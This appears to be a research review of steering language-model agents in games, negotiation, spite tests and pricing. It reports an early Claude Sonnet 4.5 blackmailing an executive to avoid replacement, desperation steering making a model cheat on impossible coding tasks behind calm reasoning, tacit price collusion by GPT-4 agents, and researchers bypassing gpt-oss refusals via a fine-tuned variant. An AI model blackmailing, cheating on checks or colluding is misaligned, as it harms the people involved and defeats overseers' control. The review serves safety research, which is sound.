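Suppose an agent plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs Chojnacki uses. Each player earns 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the other earns 0. The agent cooperates 80% of the time after its partner has cooperated and 20% of the time after a defection. An experimenter steers the agent only in the first round, making it 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate in that round.

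Affonso's scripted opponents include "always defect", which defects whatever the agent does, and "tit-for-tat", which cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move.

| Round | Change in the agent's cooperation against tit-for-tat (points) | Change against always defect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | +10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | +3.6 | 0 |
| Sum over a long game | +25 | +10 |

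Against the defector, the agent cooperates 20% of the time from the second round onwards, with or without steering. The effect lasts one round and lowers the agent's score by 0.3 points on average.

A tit-for-tat partner copies the agent's previous move, so if a push makes the agent 10 points more likely to cooperate in round 1, the partner becomes 10 points more likely to cooperate in round 2. The agent cooperates 60 points more often after the partner cooperates than after it defects, so its own cooperation rises by 0.6 × 10 = 6 points in round 3. Over a long game, the push adds an average of 0.25 cooperative moves by each player.

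Steering in every round has a larger effect. Suppose it raises the agent's two cooperation rates to 90% and 30%. Against the defector, cooperation rises by the same 10 points, from 20% to 30%, and average earnings fall from 2.4 to 2.1 per round. Tit-for-tat cooperates as often as the agent does in the long run, so without steering the agent's cooperation rate x satisfies

x = 0.8x + 0.2(1 − x),

which gives 50%. With steering the rate is 75%, and the agent's earnings rise from 3.75 to 4.31 per round. A 10-point change in each decision has become a 25-point change in behaviour.

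The effect grows more when the agent reciprocates more strongly. With Claude Opus 4.6's rates in Affonso's data (92.8% and 4.5%), the first-round push would make the agent cooperate about 0.4 more times over ten rounds against tit-for-tat. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperates even after its partner has, so the effect would fade almost immediately.

The example assumes that the agent responds only to its partner. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that models' choices depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's. If the agent instead repeated its own last move 80% of the time, the push would add 25 points against either opponent, and the agent would keep losing payoff by cooperating with the defector.

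### How models respond to history

Language models differ in how they respond to earlier moves. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, found that they adjust within a few rounds when an opponent switches strategy. Mixtral 8x7B was less flexible in Chojnacki's preliminary experiment of 250 games, each up to 50 rounds long, against opponents that moved at random. It tended to keep defecting if the opponent defected early.

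Even against an opponent that always cooperated, Mixtral defected about 20% of the time in some games and about 80% in others. The prompt was also the same each time, so the difference came from the small amount of randomness in how the model picks its words. An experimenter who compared one steered game with one unsteered game could easily mistake this difference for an effect of steering.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied how many past rounds the prompt showed, from none to 80, in games of up to 500 rounds. Seven open-weight models played four games with copies of themselves. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of prisoner's dilemma rounds with two past rounds in the prompt but in only 20.6% with 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more however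 many past rounds the prompt showed.

The content of the history mattered as well as its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an invented cooperative one and kept the prompt equally long, much of the cooperation returned. A steered defection could therefore keep affecting play after the steering stops, as long as it remains visible in the history. Longer histories also made repeated runs of the same game diverge more, which the researchers attribute to early accidents that set off cycles of retaliation.

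How the prompt presents past play is another variable. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) compares tables, narratives and summary statistics under the same rules. Reputation can also spread an effect beyond the original pair of players. To exclude this, *SODE* (2026) has five agents play each other in ten-round matches without knowing who their partner is, and shows them only anonymous totals from earlier matches. A steering experiment with the same design could separate retaliation within a match from reputation effects.

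### Good faith, trust and the colour green

Chojnacki's steering experiment has no live opponent. Each result below is the probability of defecting in the fourth round, averaged over the 64 possible histories of the first three rounds.

The main result comes from steering Llama-3-8B with an SAE feature that responds to phrases such as "good faith" and "bad faith". The average probability of defecting was 47% with steering in one direction and 75% in the other, compared with about 70% without steering. Steering therefore lowered defection by about 23 percentage points in one direction and raised it by about 5 in the other. The abstract says that the feature lowers defection by 28 points, which is the difference between the two steered versions of the model.

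It is also unclear which steering direction produces which result, because adding the feature gives 47% in the main text but 75% in the appendix. The feature's label doesn't show which is correct, since the feature responds to both good faith and bad faith.

Steering the same model with an "environment" feature had a larger effect, with defection at 42% in one direction and 95% in the other. A similar feature in Gemma-2 2B gave 34% and 84%. Chojnacki describes this as an unexpected concept that the models share, but the feature may just make the word "green" more likely, because the prompt calls the cooperative choice "project green". Swapping the colours would test this explanation. If it is right, the steering that now increases cooperation would increase defection.

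Steering Gemma-2B with a "sacrifice" feature produced defection rates between 22% and 69%, compared with about 55% without steering. The feature responds to several themes, including hope, victims and opposition to violence, so its effect is hard to attribute to sacrifice. For individual game histories, the probability of defecting often both rose and fell as steering strength increased.

Chojnacki also tried a Gemma-2B feature that responds to mentions of trust, which seems highly relevant to the game. The feature wasn't active on the game prompt, and steering with it barely changed the choice, with defection at 47% in one direction and 50% in the other. The prompt never uses the word "trust", and the feature may detect the word rather than the situation. Gemma could still represent its partner's reliability through other features or at another layer. But an overseer who monitored only the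 "trust" feature would see no activity during a game in which trust matters a great deal.

Averaging over fixed histories also limits what we can predict from the 28-point figure. Three rounds of mutual cooperation count for only 1/64 of the average, but a cooperative agent playing against tit-for-tat would see no other history. The study measures how steering changes the reply to a given history, like the initial 10 points in the example above, but not how the game would then develop.

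### A direction that depends on the words

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) examined steered replies and live games in separate experiments. In the live games, pairs of models played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. When they had to name a move without reasoning first, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B always cooperated with copies of themselves, while Llama-3-8B almost always defected. When the 8B model played one of the larger models, the larger model's cooperation collapsed.

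The researchers then computed a mean-difference direction for cooperation at layer 22 of the 8B model. At the last token of the prompt, they set the activation's component along this direction to a series of fixed values. As the value rose, the model's choice moved steadily from certain defection to almost certain cooperation. These measurements come from single decisions after invented histories, so they don't show whether a steered 8B model would keep a larger partner cooperating for 50 rounds.

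The cooperative pattern depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". It persisted when the researchers removed the game's name and rescaled the payoffs, but disappeared when they gave the moves neutral labels. A model's full cooperation in the original game is therefore weak evidence about how it would act in a business dispute with the same incentives.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also converted the activation at each layer of the 8B model into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The probability of cooperating stayed below 50% through layer 23, rose to 95% at layer 30 and fell to 39% at the final layer. A prediction based only on layer 30 would therefore have been cooperation, although the final output favoured defection.

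A probe at any layer could also distinguish histories in which the opponent had repeatedly cooperated from those in which it had repeatedly defected. This was an easy test, because no history mixed the two moves. But the model's most likely choice was defection after both kinds of history, so even identifying the opponent's record perfectly wouldn't have helped predict which move the model favoured.

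### Looking for deception in the prisoner's dilemma

An exploratory hackathon project searched for warning signs in Llama-3.3-70B as it played up to 50 rounds. The team prompted each agent to follow a particular strategy, such as always cooperating or always defecting. After a game, they ran the full history through the model and recorded the most active SAE features at layer 50. In a defecting agent, a feature labelled as people falling for deception or trickery scored 838, and one about trust in relationships scored 201.

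The team first saw this as a difference between defectors and cooperators. In follow-up runs, however, deception-related features were active almost regardless of strategy, so the team couldn't use them to distinguish an agent that exploited its partner from one that cooperated.

A simpler explanation is that the features about trickery might be responding to the prompt's story, in which a prosecutor offers a deal to each of two arrested people in separate interrogation rooms. A player can also defect without deceiving anyone, because players only have to choose a move. One control would be to record the same features while the model reads a similar interrogation story without a game. Another would be to give the game a neutral setting and let one player send messages that are sometimes false.

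The project also compared feature steering with prompting. Steering generally seemed stronger, but the comparison was qualitative and the team drew no firm conclusion from it.

### Steering a buyer's messages

In a negotiation, the history of play includes what the players say, so a buyer can change its tone, its offer or both, and the seller may respond to either. Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, steered Llama-3.1-8B as the buyer while Mistral-7B played the seller. The models took over conversations from Craigslist Bargain, a dataset of negotiations over second-hand goods, after the seller had made a concession.

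The researchers first searched for the best place to steer, using a fast approximation of activation patching on short prompts whose next word could be either cooperative or uncooperative, such as "possible" or "impossible". For negotiation, this search identified layers 2 and 4. They then built a steering vector from at least 11 accommodating and 11 uncooperative messages. In one pair, the accommodating message suggests meeting at around $70, and the uncooperative one makes a final offer of $60.

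They measured how often the seller agreed, by searching its last message for keywords, and how far the price improved on the one in the original conversation. They also counted markers of politeness. The comparison prompt told the buyer to be polite and get the lowest possible price. These are the results when the buyer sent a single message:

| Measure | No intervention | Prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
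| Messages with indirect requests | 11% | 24% | 37% |
| Messages with direct phrasing | 48% | 30% | 19% |
| Messages with apologies | 8% | 18% | 31% |
| Agreement rate | 3.50 | 4.08 | 4.20 |
| Price improvement for the buyer | −0.31% | 0.40% | 0.52% |

Steering changed the buyer's tone more than prompting did. It also improved the price compared with no intervention, but steering and prompting did not differ significantly in price or agreement. On a $200 item, their prices differ by 24 cents.

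The two methods also had different aims. The researchers prompted the buyer to seek the lowest price, but they derived the vector from messages that offered a compromise. The difference in tone may therefore reflect these aims rather than an advantage of steering. A fairer comparison would use a prompt that tells the buyer to be accommodating.

The agreement measure also has problems. The rates appear to be percentages, which would mean that only about one negotiation in 25 ended in agreement. Yet the researchers report a rate of 78% in the runs they used to choose the steering coefficient. In the longer conversations, rates of 4.08 with prompting and 6.64 with steering would correspond to about 21 and 34 agreements out of 515. With so few agreements, the study could have missed a real difference.

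In these longer conversations the buyer replied twice, and Chebrolu and colleagues steered neither reply, one of them or both. Expressions of gratitude appeared in 18% of cases without steering, 39% with steering in the first reply only, 44% in the second only and 51% in both. The 39% may include gratitude expressed in the steered first reply, so the second reply would have to be scored separately to show whether the effect persists after steering stops.

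Chebrolu and colleagues argue that steering effects grow over several turns, based partly on a separate experiment with emotional conversations. In that experiment, the share of positive replies was 33% with prompting and about 78% with steering in both replies. It was also about 78% with no steering, so steering can't explain the difference.

Even without steering, tone can be a poor guide to concessions. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) found that agents whose position was dismissed by the other side lowered their bids 40% of the time in negotiations that ended in agreement and 23% of the time in ones that broke down. Confrontational replies were a less clear sign of the outcome, because agents could argue and concede in the same exchange. This result and the gap Sun and Zhang found between forgiving language and forgiving choices give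 researchers a reason to score offers separately from words.

### Knowing what the other side wants

A negotiator who knows the other side's priorities should be able to concede terms it cares little about in exchange for something valuable. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model, negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery time, colour and warranty. Each copy had private weights that set each term's value to it.

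The researchers gave a ranked summary of the other side's priorities to neither player, one player or both, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. They scaled each player's result so that 0 is the value of walking away and 1 is the value of its ideal deal.

When only the seller had the summary, the seller's average result fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors. The seller's loss is less than two and could be due to chance, but the summary clearly didn't help the seller.

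Another language model extracted the players' beliefs from their written reasoning and compared them with the true weights. Informed players identified the other side's priorities early and accurately, so the seller's problem was not a failure to understand the buyer. Buyers' accuracy passed 70% by the middle of the negotiation, while sellers' beliefs improved more slowly.

In their offers, sellers tended to move towards what they believed the buyer wanted, but seldom gained on their own most important terms when they did so, while buyers tended to hold out. The final price was much more closely related to the first price proposed than to the weight either player placed on price.

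The seller did act on its beliefs, but in a way that benefited the buyer. An altruistic seller would behave similarly, because the summary shows which concessions the buyer would value most. But the same model held out when it played the buyer, so a single welfare weight can't explain its behaviour in both roles.

Cosentino and colleagues also tried requiring both players to name a concession and a demand before every offer. Among informed players, this raised the share of negotiations without a deal from 13% to 20%, and the deals they reached were no more efficient. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the players didn't coordinate them across turns.

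The study is an indirect test of what a probe could predict, because it reads beliefs from written reasoning rather than activations, and informed players could copy many of those beliefs from the prompt. Even a probe that perfectly decoded the buyer's priorities from the seller's activations wouldn't show whether the seller was about to exploit, accommodate or ignore them. An overseer would also need to know how the seller's offers change when those priorities change.

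### Learning from whole interactions

Most steering directions come from separate answers, which contain no information about how a partner will respond. In *Steering LLMs for Multi-agent Decision-making using Representation Learning*, Huh and Mohapatra instead learn them from records of agents interacting. Their method infers hidden variables that describe how the interaction develops, trains them to stay consistent over time, and then uses them to steer the model.

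The method was tested on γ-Bench, a collection of cooperative, competitive and mixed games. The paper's abstract reports consistent improvements in social and strategic performance across several families of open models, but gives no effect sizes.

The method could improve performance without having found a trait such as altruism, because a higher score might come from cooperating more in one game and exploiting an opponent in another. To identify a trait, researchers could set one of the learned variables to several values and check whether increasing it shifts the model's concern for others in the same direction across games. They would need to repeat the test with opponents that reciprocate and opponents that ignore the model's moves, because an opponent's replies can amplify or cancel the effect of the same change.

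## Spite as distinct from selfishness

A selfish agent harms others only when it benefits, so an overseer can restrain it by making harm unprofitable. This may not stop a spiteful agent, which will accept a loss to make someone else worse off.

Macé and colleagues call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has an intrinsic motive to frustrate other agents' preferences. "Intrinsic" means the agent values the harm itself and not just what it gains from it. An agent that punishes cheats only to discourage further cheating is therefore not spiteful, even if its punishments look the same as a spiteful agent's.

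The definition covers generalised spite, a negative welfare weight on everyone. It also covers vengefulness, and spite towards a particular group, where the weight turns negative only for certain partners.

### How training could make an agent spiteful

Macé and colleagues describe four ways spite could arise. In one, spite commits an agent to fight even at a loss, which brings it better offers if others know about the commitment. In the evolutionary models they cite, selection doesn't favour wanting others' payoffs to be higher or lower when nobody can observe that preference.

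Harming others can also directly raise an agent's score. Suppose training rewards each of n agents for its own payoff minus the average payoff of the others. This puts a welfare weight of −1/(n − 1) on each other agent's payoff, which is −1 for two agents and −1/3 for four. An agent that learns to value this difference may keep harming others after training, even when it is no longer scored against them.

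A model could pick up spite by imitation, since people often retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them. Spite could also come from a useful habit that generalises badly. For example, agents may learn to cooperate because each threatens to punish any defection for ever. If nobody defects, nobody carries out the threat, so training never corrects punishments that are far too harsh.

Developers could guard against these causes with little effort by scoring agents on absolute rather than relative performance, and by filtering spiteful behaviour out of the human examples they train on.

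### Conflict and exploitation

A spiteful agent loses less from conflict than a selfish one and gains more from winning, because the other side ends up with less. Suppose two agents can split 100 equally or fight over it. Fighting destroys 40, and the winner takes the remaining 60. A selfish agent prefers to fight only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 83%. With a welfare weight of −0.25 the threshold falls to 70%, and with −0.5 it falls to 61%. An agent that wrongly believes it has a 75% chance would settle if it were selfish but fight if its weight were −0.25.

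A less spiteful AI may get worse deals, which matters most if that AI shares human values. Macé and colleagues expect the effect to be small, because competitors may not know how spiteful the AI is, or may already have committed to a way of bargaining. But if competitors don't know, spite is also useless as a commitment, and training is less likely to produce it. The risk of exploitation is therefore greatest when competitors can tell how spiteful the AI is, which is also when the commitment argument is strongest.

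### Subtracting an altruism direction

Subtracting an altruism direction may not produce spite, however much of it an experimenter subtracts. It could work if the model represented concern for others along a single line, from altruism through selfishness to spite, but spite may lie in a different direction. In the earlier example with three numbers, altruistic answers averaged (2, 1, 0) and selfish ones (0, 1, 1), which gave an altruism direction of (2, 0, −1). If spiteful answers averaged (0, 3, 1), moving from selfishness to spite would change only the second number. The altruism direction has a zero there, so no multiple of it would produce that change.

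The existing evidence fits this second view better. In Qwen 2.5-7B, Sun and Zhang found that negative steering had weak effects and eventually increased the amounts offered. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* did lower gifts, contributions and investments, but selfish and spiteful players both choose zero for all three.

In the ultimatum game, spite should raise the smallest offer that a responder accepts. Negative steering lowered that amount in Llama, which fits selfishness or a general tendency to answer with small numbers. Neither study let the model pay to harm a partner who had done nothing wrong, so subtracting altruism might still have effects that these games don't measure.

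### Steering towards "dark" traits

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct directly towards the three antisocial traits that psychologists call the dark triad: Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy.

They had the model answer 140 questionnaire items twice, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one. They then steered with the three SAE features that differed most between the two sets of answers. These features were labelled manipulation and control, disregard for societal expectations, and acting without consequences. For comparison, they chose three other features by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic".

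They measured the effects with a dark triad questionnaire, an empathy questionnaire, 12 everyday scenarios, 20 moral dilemmas, and a game in which a sender can mislead a receiver about which option pays more. These are some of the results, all on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Measure | No steering | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Dark triad questionnaire | 2.56 | 3.31 |
| Callousness | 1.77 | 3.73 |
| Enjoyment of others' suffering | 1.25 | 2.33 |
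| Ability to understand others' emotions | 3.92 | 3.50 |
| Everyday scenarios (average) | 1.38 | 2.15 |
| Scenario: report a colleague's error for personal advantage | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Scenario: retaliate for a public insult | 2.00 | 3.40 |
| Scenario: let a colleague take the blame | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scenario: hide a car's defect from a buyer | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Steering raised exploitation, callousness and aggression, but not deception. The sender-receiver game adds little to this finding. The model kept recommending option B even after the researchers swapped the two options' payoffs, so its answers didn't depend on which message was true. The two deception scenarios are better evidence. When a prompt told the model to be Machiavellian, its average over the 12 scenarios rose to 4.83, which is possible only if both deception scenarios scored at least 3. The prompt could therefore raise their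 scores, but steering left them at 1. However, two scenarios are too few to establish that exploitation and deception are separate.

The three features also had different effects individually. The manipulation feature increased exploitation without affecting aggression or callousness, while "acting without consequences" increased both aggression and callousness. Berg and Lulla say that the combined effect on the scenarios exceeded the sum of the separate effects, but in their averages the combined increase (0.77) was smaller than that sum (0.85). Retaliation for an insult did rise much more in combination, scoring 3.40 with all three features and at most 2.40 with any single one.

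The features chosen by label raised the dark triad score to 2.96 but didn't increase the scenario score. A feature labelled "spite" could likewise change how a model describes itself without changing what it chooses.

Most of what increased in this study is closer to ruthless selfishness than to spite. The manipulative character used to find the features acts "for personal gain", and the exploitation scenarios offer the model an advantage. The result closest to spite is the rise in enjoyment of others' suffering, but it comes from a questionnaire. Even in the scenarios, the model was told it was taking a personality questionnaire and answered only with a digit from 1 to 5, so it never had to give anything up to harm someone.

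The reported effect sizes are also easy to misread. On the scenarios, the average score changed by 0.77 points and stayed on the harmless side of the scale. This amounts to more than ten standard deviations only because the standard deviation is taken across five repeated runs that gave almost identical answers.

Subtracting the dark features didn't make the model kinder, just as subtracting the altruism direction didn't produce the opposite of altruism. The model's scenario score barely changed, and it endorsed harm more often in the moral dilemmas. The rate rose from 20% to 40% where the harm achieved little, and from 20% to 36% where it served a greater good.

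### Extracting a direction for evil

A direction for spite may also be hard to extract because models refuse to write the necessary examples. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, ran into this problem with "evil", one of 53 traits they examined in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They sorted the traits into three groups:

- natural, if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 for the trait and steering added little;
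- steerable, if the model started lower and steering raised the score by at least 10 points;
- intractable, if steering had little effect or the usual method gave no usable direction.

The researchers could steer the evil trait in Qwen but not in gpt-oss. gpt-oss refused to produce evil answers when its instructions contained the word "evil", so the researchers had no evil activations to compare with the harmless ones.

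They got around this with a public variant of gpt-oss that someone had fine-tuned to put completing a task above honesty and consent. This variant did write evil answers, and the researchers added the resulting direction to the original model. At the best layer and strength, the average evil score reached 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4, so many answers were near one end of the scale or the other. When the model still refused, it often started reasoning towards harmful content before refusing.

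The failure of the standard method therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a direction for the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* provides further evidence. It took evil directions from pretraining checkpoints, which predate any safety training, and added them to the finished Apertus-8B-Instruct, raising its evil score by 11 to 44 points.

Zeng and colleagues' 53 traits include neither spite nor altruism. Their "evil" trait is too broad to stand in for spite because its description covers any harmful, deceptive or malicious outcome, including harm for profit. They also didn't compare their directions with random vectors, so some of the effects may not be specific to the trait.

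When they steered Qwen towards anger and evil together, it showed less of each than when they steered it towards one alone, which suggests that hostile traits don't simply add up. The traits may conflict, or two vectors at full strength may just have pushed the activations too far.

### Anger and hostility in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anger can lead people to harm others even when doing so also harms themselves, so steering a model with an anger vector might have a similar effect. Sofroniew and colleagues built 171 emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Several represent hostile emotions, and the vectors for anger, hostility and frustration form a cluster.

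In one experiment, Claude repeatedly chose between two activities from a list of 64, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The ratings ranged from 583 for helping to defraud elderly people to 2,465 for being trusted with something important. The more active the "hostile" vector was while Claude read about an activity, the lower the activity's rating tended to be (a correlation of −0.74). Adding the vector while Claude read about an activity lowered its rating by 303 points on average.

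Adding the hostility vector therefore made Claude avoid the activity. The vector may mark an activity as unpleasant or harmful without making Claude more inclined to harm anyone. The "angry" vector was similarly active when a user asked for help getting young, low-income people to spend more, so a high reading can accompany an objection to harm. The vectors also respond to the emotions of other characters in the text, so a high anger reading in a negotiation might reflect the other side's message.

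The result closest to spite comes from a test in which the model plays a company's email assistant. It learns that it is about to be replaced, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues tested an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which blackmailed the executive 22% of the time without steering. Moderate steering towards anger raised that rate. Under strong steering towards anger, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which hurt the executive but destroyed the model's own leverage.

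A spiteful agent might do the same, but so might one seeking revenge for being replaced. Strong steering could also have impaired the model's planning, so that it didn't foresee losing its leverage. The increase in blackmail under moderate steering is even weaker evidence of spite, because the rate also rose when the researchers steered the model towards desperation or away from nervousness.

The model's tone might not reveal a hostile motive. In a separate test with impossible programming tasks, steering the model towards desperation made it cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning was calm and methodical.

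### Costly harm in existing games

No published experiment appears to have built a spite direction from the difference between spiteful and selfish behaviour and then tested it in bargaining or public goods games.

The nearest steering result comes from Sun and Zhang's punishment scenario, where they found that steering Qwen towards forgiveness made it less forgiving. In that scenario Qwen has less than its partner and has also been wronged, so it could pay to reduce the partner's payoff out of spite, envy or revenge. Li and Shirado likewise let unsteered models use costly punishment only against players who had broken a norm of cooperation.

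Some unsteered models do give up points to lower another's score. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, let eight models choose how to allocate points between themselves and a peer. In one version the options were:

| Option | Own points | Peer's points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −2 |
| D | −1 | −6 |

A model that chooses B over A gives up one point and takes six from the peer. Envy could explain this choice, because A leaves the model behind the peer. Envy can't explain choosing C or D over B, because B already puts the model ahead. A player who places a fixed welfare weight on the peer's payoff prefers C to B only if that weight is below −2/3. Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that heavily penalised the peer, even when they reduced its own payoff, while Mistral Small 3.2 remained cooperative.

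The prompts described the task as an evaluation and told each model whether it was leading or lagging. Llama may therefore have been trying to win rather than to harm its peer, and the study doesn't distinguish between these motives.

### A test with paid destruction

Economists have also studied how spite differs from selfishness in people. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) let two players decide how much of each other's money to destroy. Players destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions when random losses could hide their choice, but rarely when everyone could see who was responsible. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, found that most people would pay to destroy other players' money, and that richer players lost more. Some cared about whether the other person deserved the money, so people may pay to destroy money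 for several reasons.

A test for language models could let the player pay 1 to destroy k of its partner's payoff, while varying three conditions:

- **Position.** The player has 60 and the partner 40, or the other way round.
- **Prior harm.** Chance sets these amounts, or the partner has just taken 10 from the player. To end up ahead despite the theft, the player starts with 70 against 30. To end up behind, both start with 50.
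- **Future rounds.** The choice comes in the last round, or there are ten more rounds with the same partner, who will see what the player did.

If k is large enough to make paying worthwhile, each motive produces a different pattern.

| Motive | Ahead, unharmed | Behind, unharmed | Ahead, harmed | Behind, harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised spite | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Envy | Refuses | Pays | Refuses | Pays |
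| Revenge | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Deterrence | Refuses | Refuses | Pays only if more rounds follow | Pays only if more rounds follow |

The clearest sign of generalised spite is a player paying to reduce another player's payoff in the last round, when they are ahead and the other player has not harmed them. In earlier rounds, a spiteful player might hold back for fear of retaliation, so the last round gives a cleaner measurement. Of the four motives, only deterrence fits a purely selfish player.

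Varying k shows how strong the motive is. A player with w = −s pays when k is above 1/s, so a player that pays at k = 5 but not at k = 3 has a weight between −1/3 and −1/5. An envious player with envy parameter α pays when it is behind and k is above 1 + 1/α, the same threshold as a spiteful player with the equivalent weight. Values of k up to 10 never change who is ahead, so a player that cares only about coming first has no reason to pay.

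A model may well have several motives. Suppose that in the last round it pays to harm the other player in 5% of trials when ahead and unharmed, 25% when behind and unharmed, and 60% when ahead and harmed. Prior harm then adds 55 percentage points and being behind adds 20, so revenge is the main motive and generalised spite explains very little of the behaviour.

A test that always charges the model for reducing another player's payoff would miss the agents in *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025), which maximise their own payoff and harm others only when it costs them nothing. The test should therefore also let the model reduce the other player's payoff for free. A selfish model might do this at random, so as a comparison it should also be able to raise the other player's payoff by the same amount for free.

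Other controls can rule out simpler explanations than spite. One is to let the model pay 1 to destroy nothing. A model that does so has either misunderstood the rules or assumed that it is supposed to use the option. Another is to vary the wording, because "punishment" suggests that the partner deserves it. The prompts in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describe the same decision in four ways, including "punishment" and "deduction", and could be adapted for this.

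The experimenter could also hide the model's choice by sometimes destroying the money at random. This removes deterrence as a motive and may reveal spite that the model doesn't show in the open. Abbink and Herrmann (2009) found in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* that people destroyed money more often when chance might have destroyed it anyway.

The same idea works in a public goods game. In the prompts from *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, the player has contributed 10 tokens and the others 14, 8 and 11, and the player can pay 1 token to remove 3 from any of them. Taking tokens from the member who gave 14 would suggest spite. That member has helped the group most and has fewer tokens left than the player, so envy, revenge and deterrence would not explain the choice.

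In an ultimatum game, the responder could start with 100 and the proposer with nothing, while a computer draws the offer at random. If the responder accepts 20 out of a further 100, it finishes with 120 and the proposer with 80. If it rejects the offer, it finishes with 100 and the proposer with nothing. Rejecting leaves the responder ahead by 100 instead of 40, and it can't be revenge for a mean offer, because the proposer didn't choose the offer. Only a responder that puts a weight below −0.25 on the proposer's payoff would reject.

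To build a spite direction for these tests, researchers should subtract selfish answers from spiteful ones. If they subtracted altruistic answers instead, the direction would also contain the difference between altruism and selfishness. In the spiteful answers, the speaker should give something up to harm the other person, because harming them for gain would also be selfish. Steering along the direction should then make the model pay to destroy more of its partner's money when it has more than the partner and the partner hasn't harmed it. This effect should be larger than the effect of subtracting an altruism direction or adding a random vector of the same length. A direction that increased destruction only after the partner had taken money would represent revenge.

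## Steering pricing agents towards and away from collusion

If steering could stop pricing agents from colluding, an overseer could use it to keep prices competitive. The overseer would also want to know what steering changes in the agents. Most of the evidence comes from one simulated market that several teams have reused. The first experiments changed the agents' prompts and notes, and a later one changed their activations.

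### The same goal in two wordings

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds in the market from the earlier pricing example. The competitive price in that market is about $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.925.

Each agent receives both firms' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 rounds, along with the notes on plans and insights it wrote in the previous round. It isn't told the demand formula or that its rival is a program, and it can't send messages.

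The researchers told every agent to maximise the firm's long-run profit, but worded the rest of the instruction in two ways. In the "profit" wording, they added that the agent should not do anything that undermines profitability. In the "undercutting" wording, they invited the agent to try risky or aggressive options and pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales.

Fish and colleagues ran 21 games with each wording and averaged the results over the last 50 rounds. Prices were above the competitive level with both wordings, averaging $1.69 with the undercutting wording and significantly more with the profit wording, where total profits came close to the monopoly maximum. When the researchers asked new agents whether a lower price usually sells more, the agents said yes in 20 out of 20 trials with either wording, so the inclusion of that fact in the undercutting wording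 doesn't explain the difference.

Studies of this market usually report the profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per firm, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the profit per firm under a joint monopoly. With 100 potential buyers, π_N is 22.3 and π_M is 33.75. Firms with the undercutting wording earned 28.6, so Δ was about 0.55.

Profit gain (Δ) also depends on how steady prices are. In a later run with GPT-5.2 and the profit wording, the average price was $1.79 and Δ was about 0.43. If both firms had charged $1.79 in every round, Δ would have been 0.89. Uneven prices lower profits, so a drop in Δ can mean more competition or more erratic pricing.

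### Worries about price wars in an agent's notes

To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues searched the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans for mentions of price wars. They found 239 such sentences, of which 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60% of those 221 came from agents given the profit wording.

The researchers then tested whether such worries affect prices. They reset each game to just before one of rounds 2 to 13, replaced the agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price was 3.9 cents higher on average than in the original game. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, it was 3.8 cents lower. They erased the insights in both experiments, so the erasure alone can't explain why prices rose in one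 and fell in the other.

A worry about price wars raised prices by 5.8 cents in games with the undercutting wording but by only 2.0 cents in games with the profit wording. Agents with the profit wording may already have been pricing as if they had this worry. The effects are small compared with the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, but they were measured over a single round, and a rival's responses could make them larger or smaller.

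Fish and colleagues also estimated how the agents respond to each other. With the profit wording, the relationship was

price = constant + 0.484 × own last price + 0.103 × rival's last price.

If the rival cuts its price by 10 cents, the agent lowers its own by about one cent in the next round. If the rival's cut is permanent, the agent's price eventually falls by about two cents. With the undercutting wording, the coefficient on the rival's price was only 0.022.

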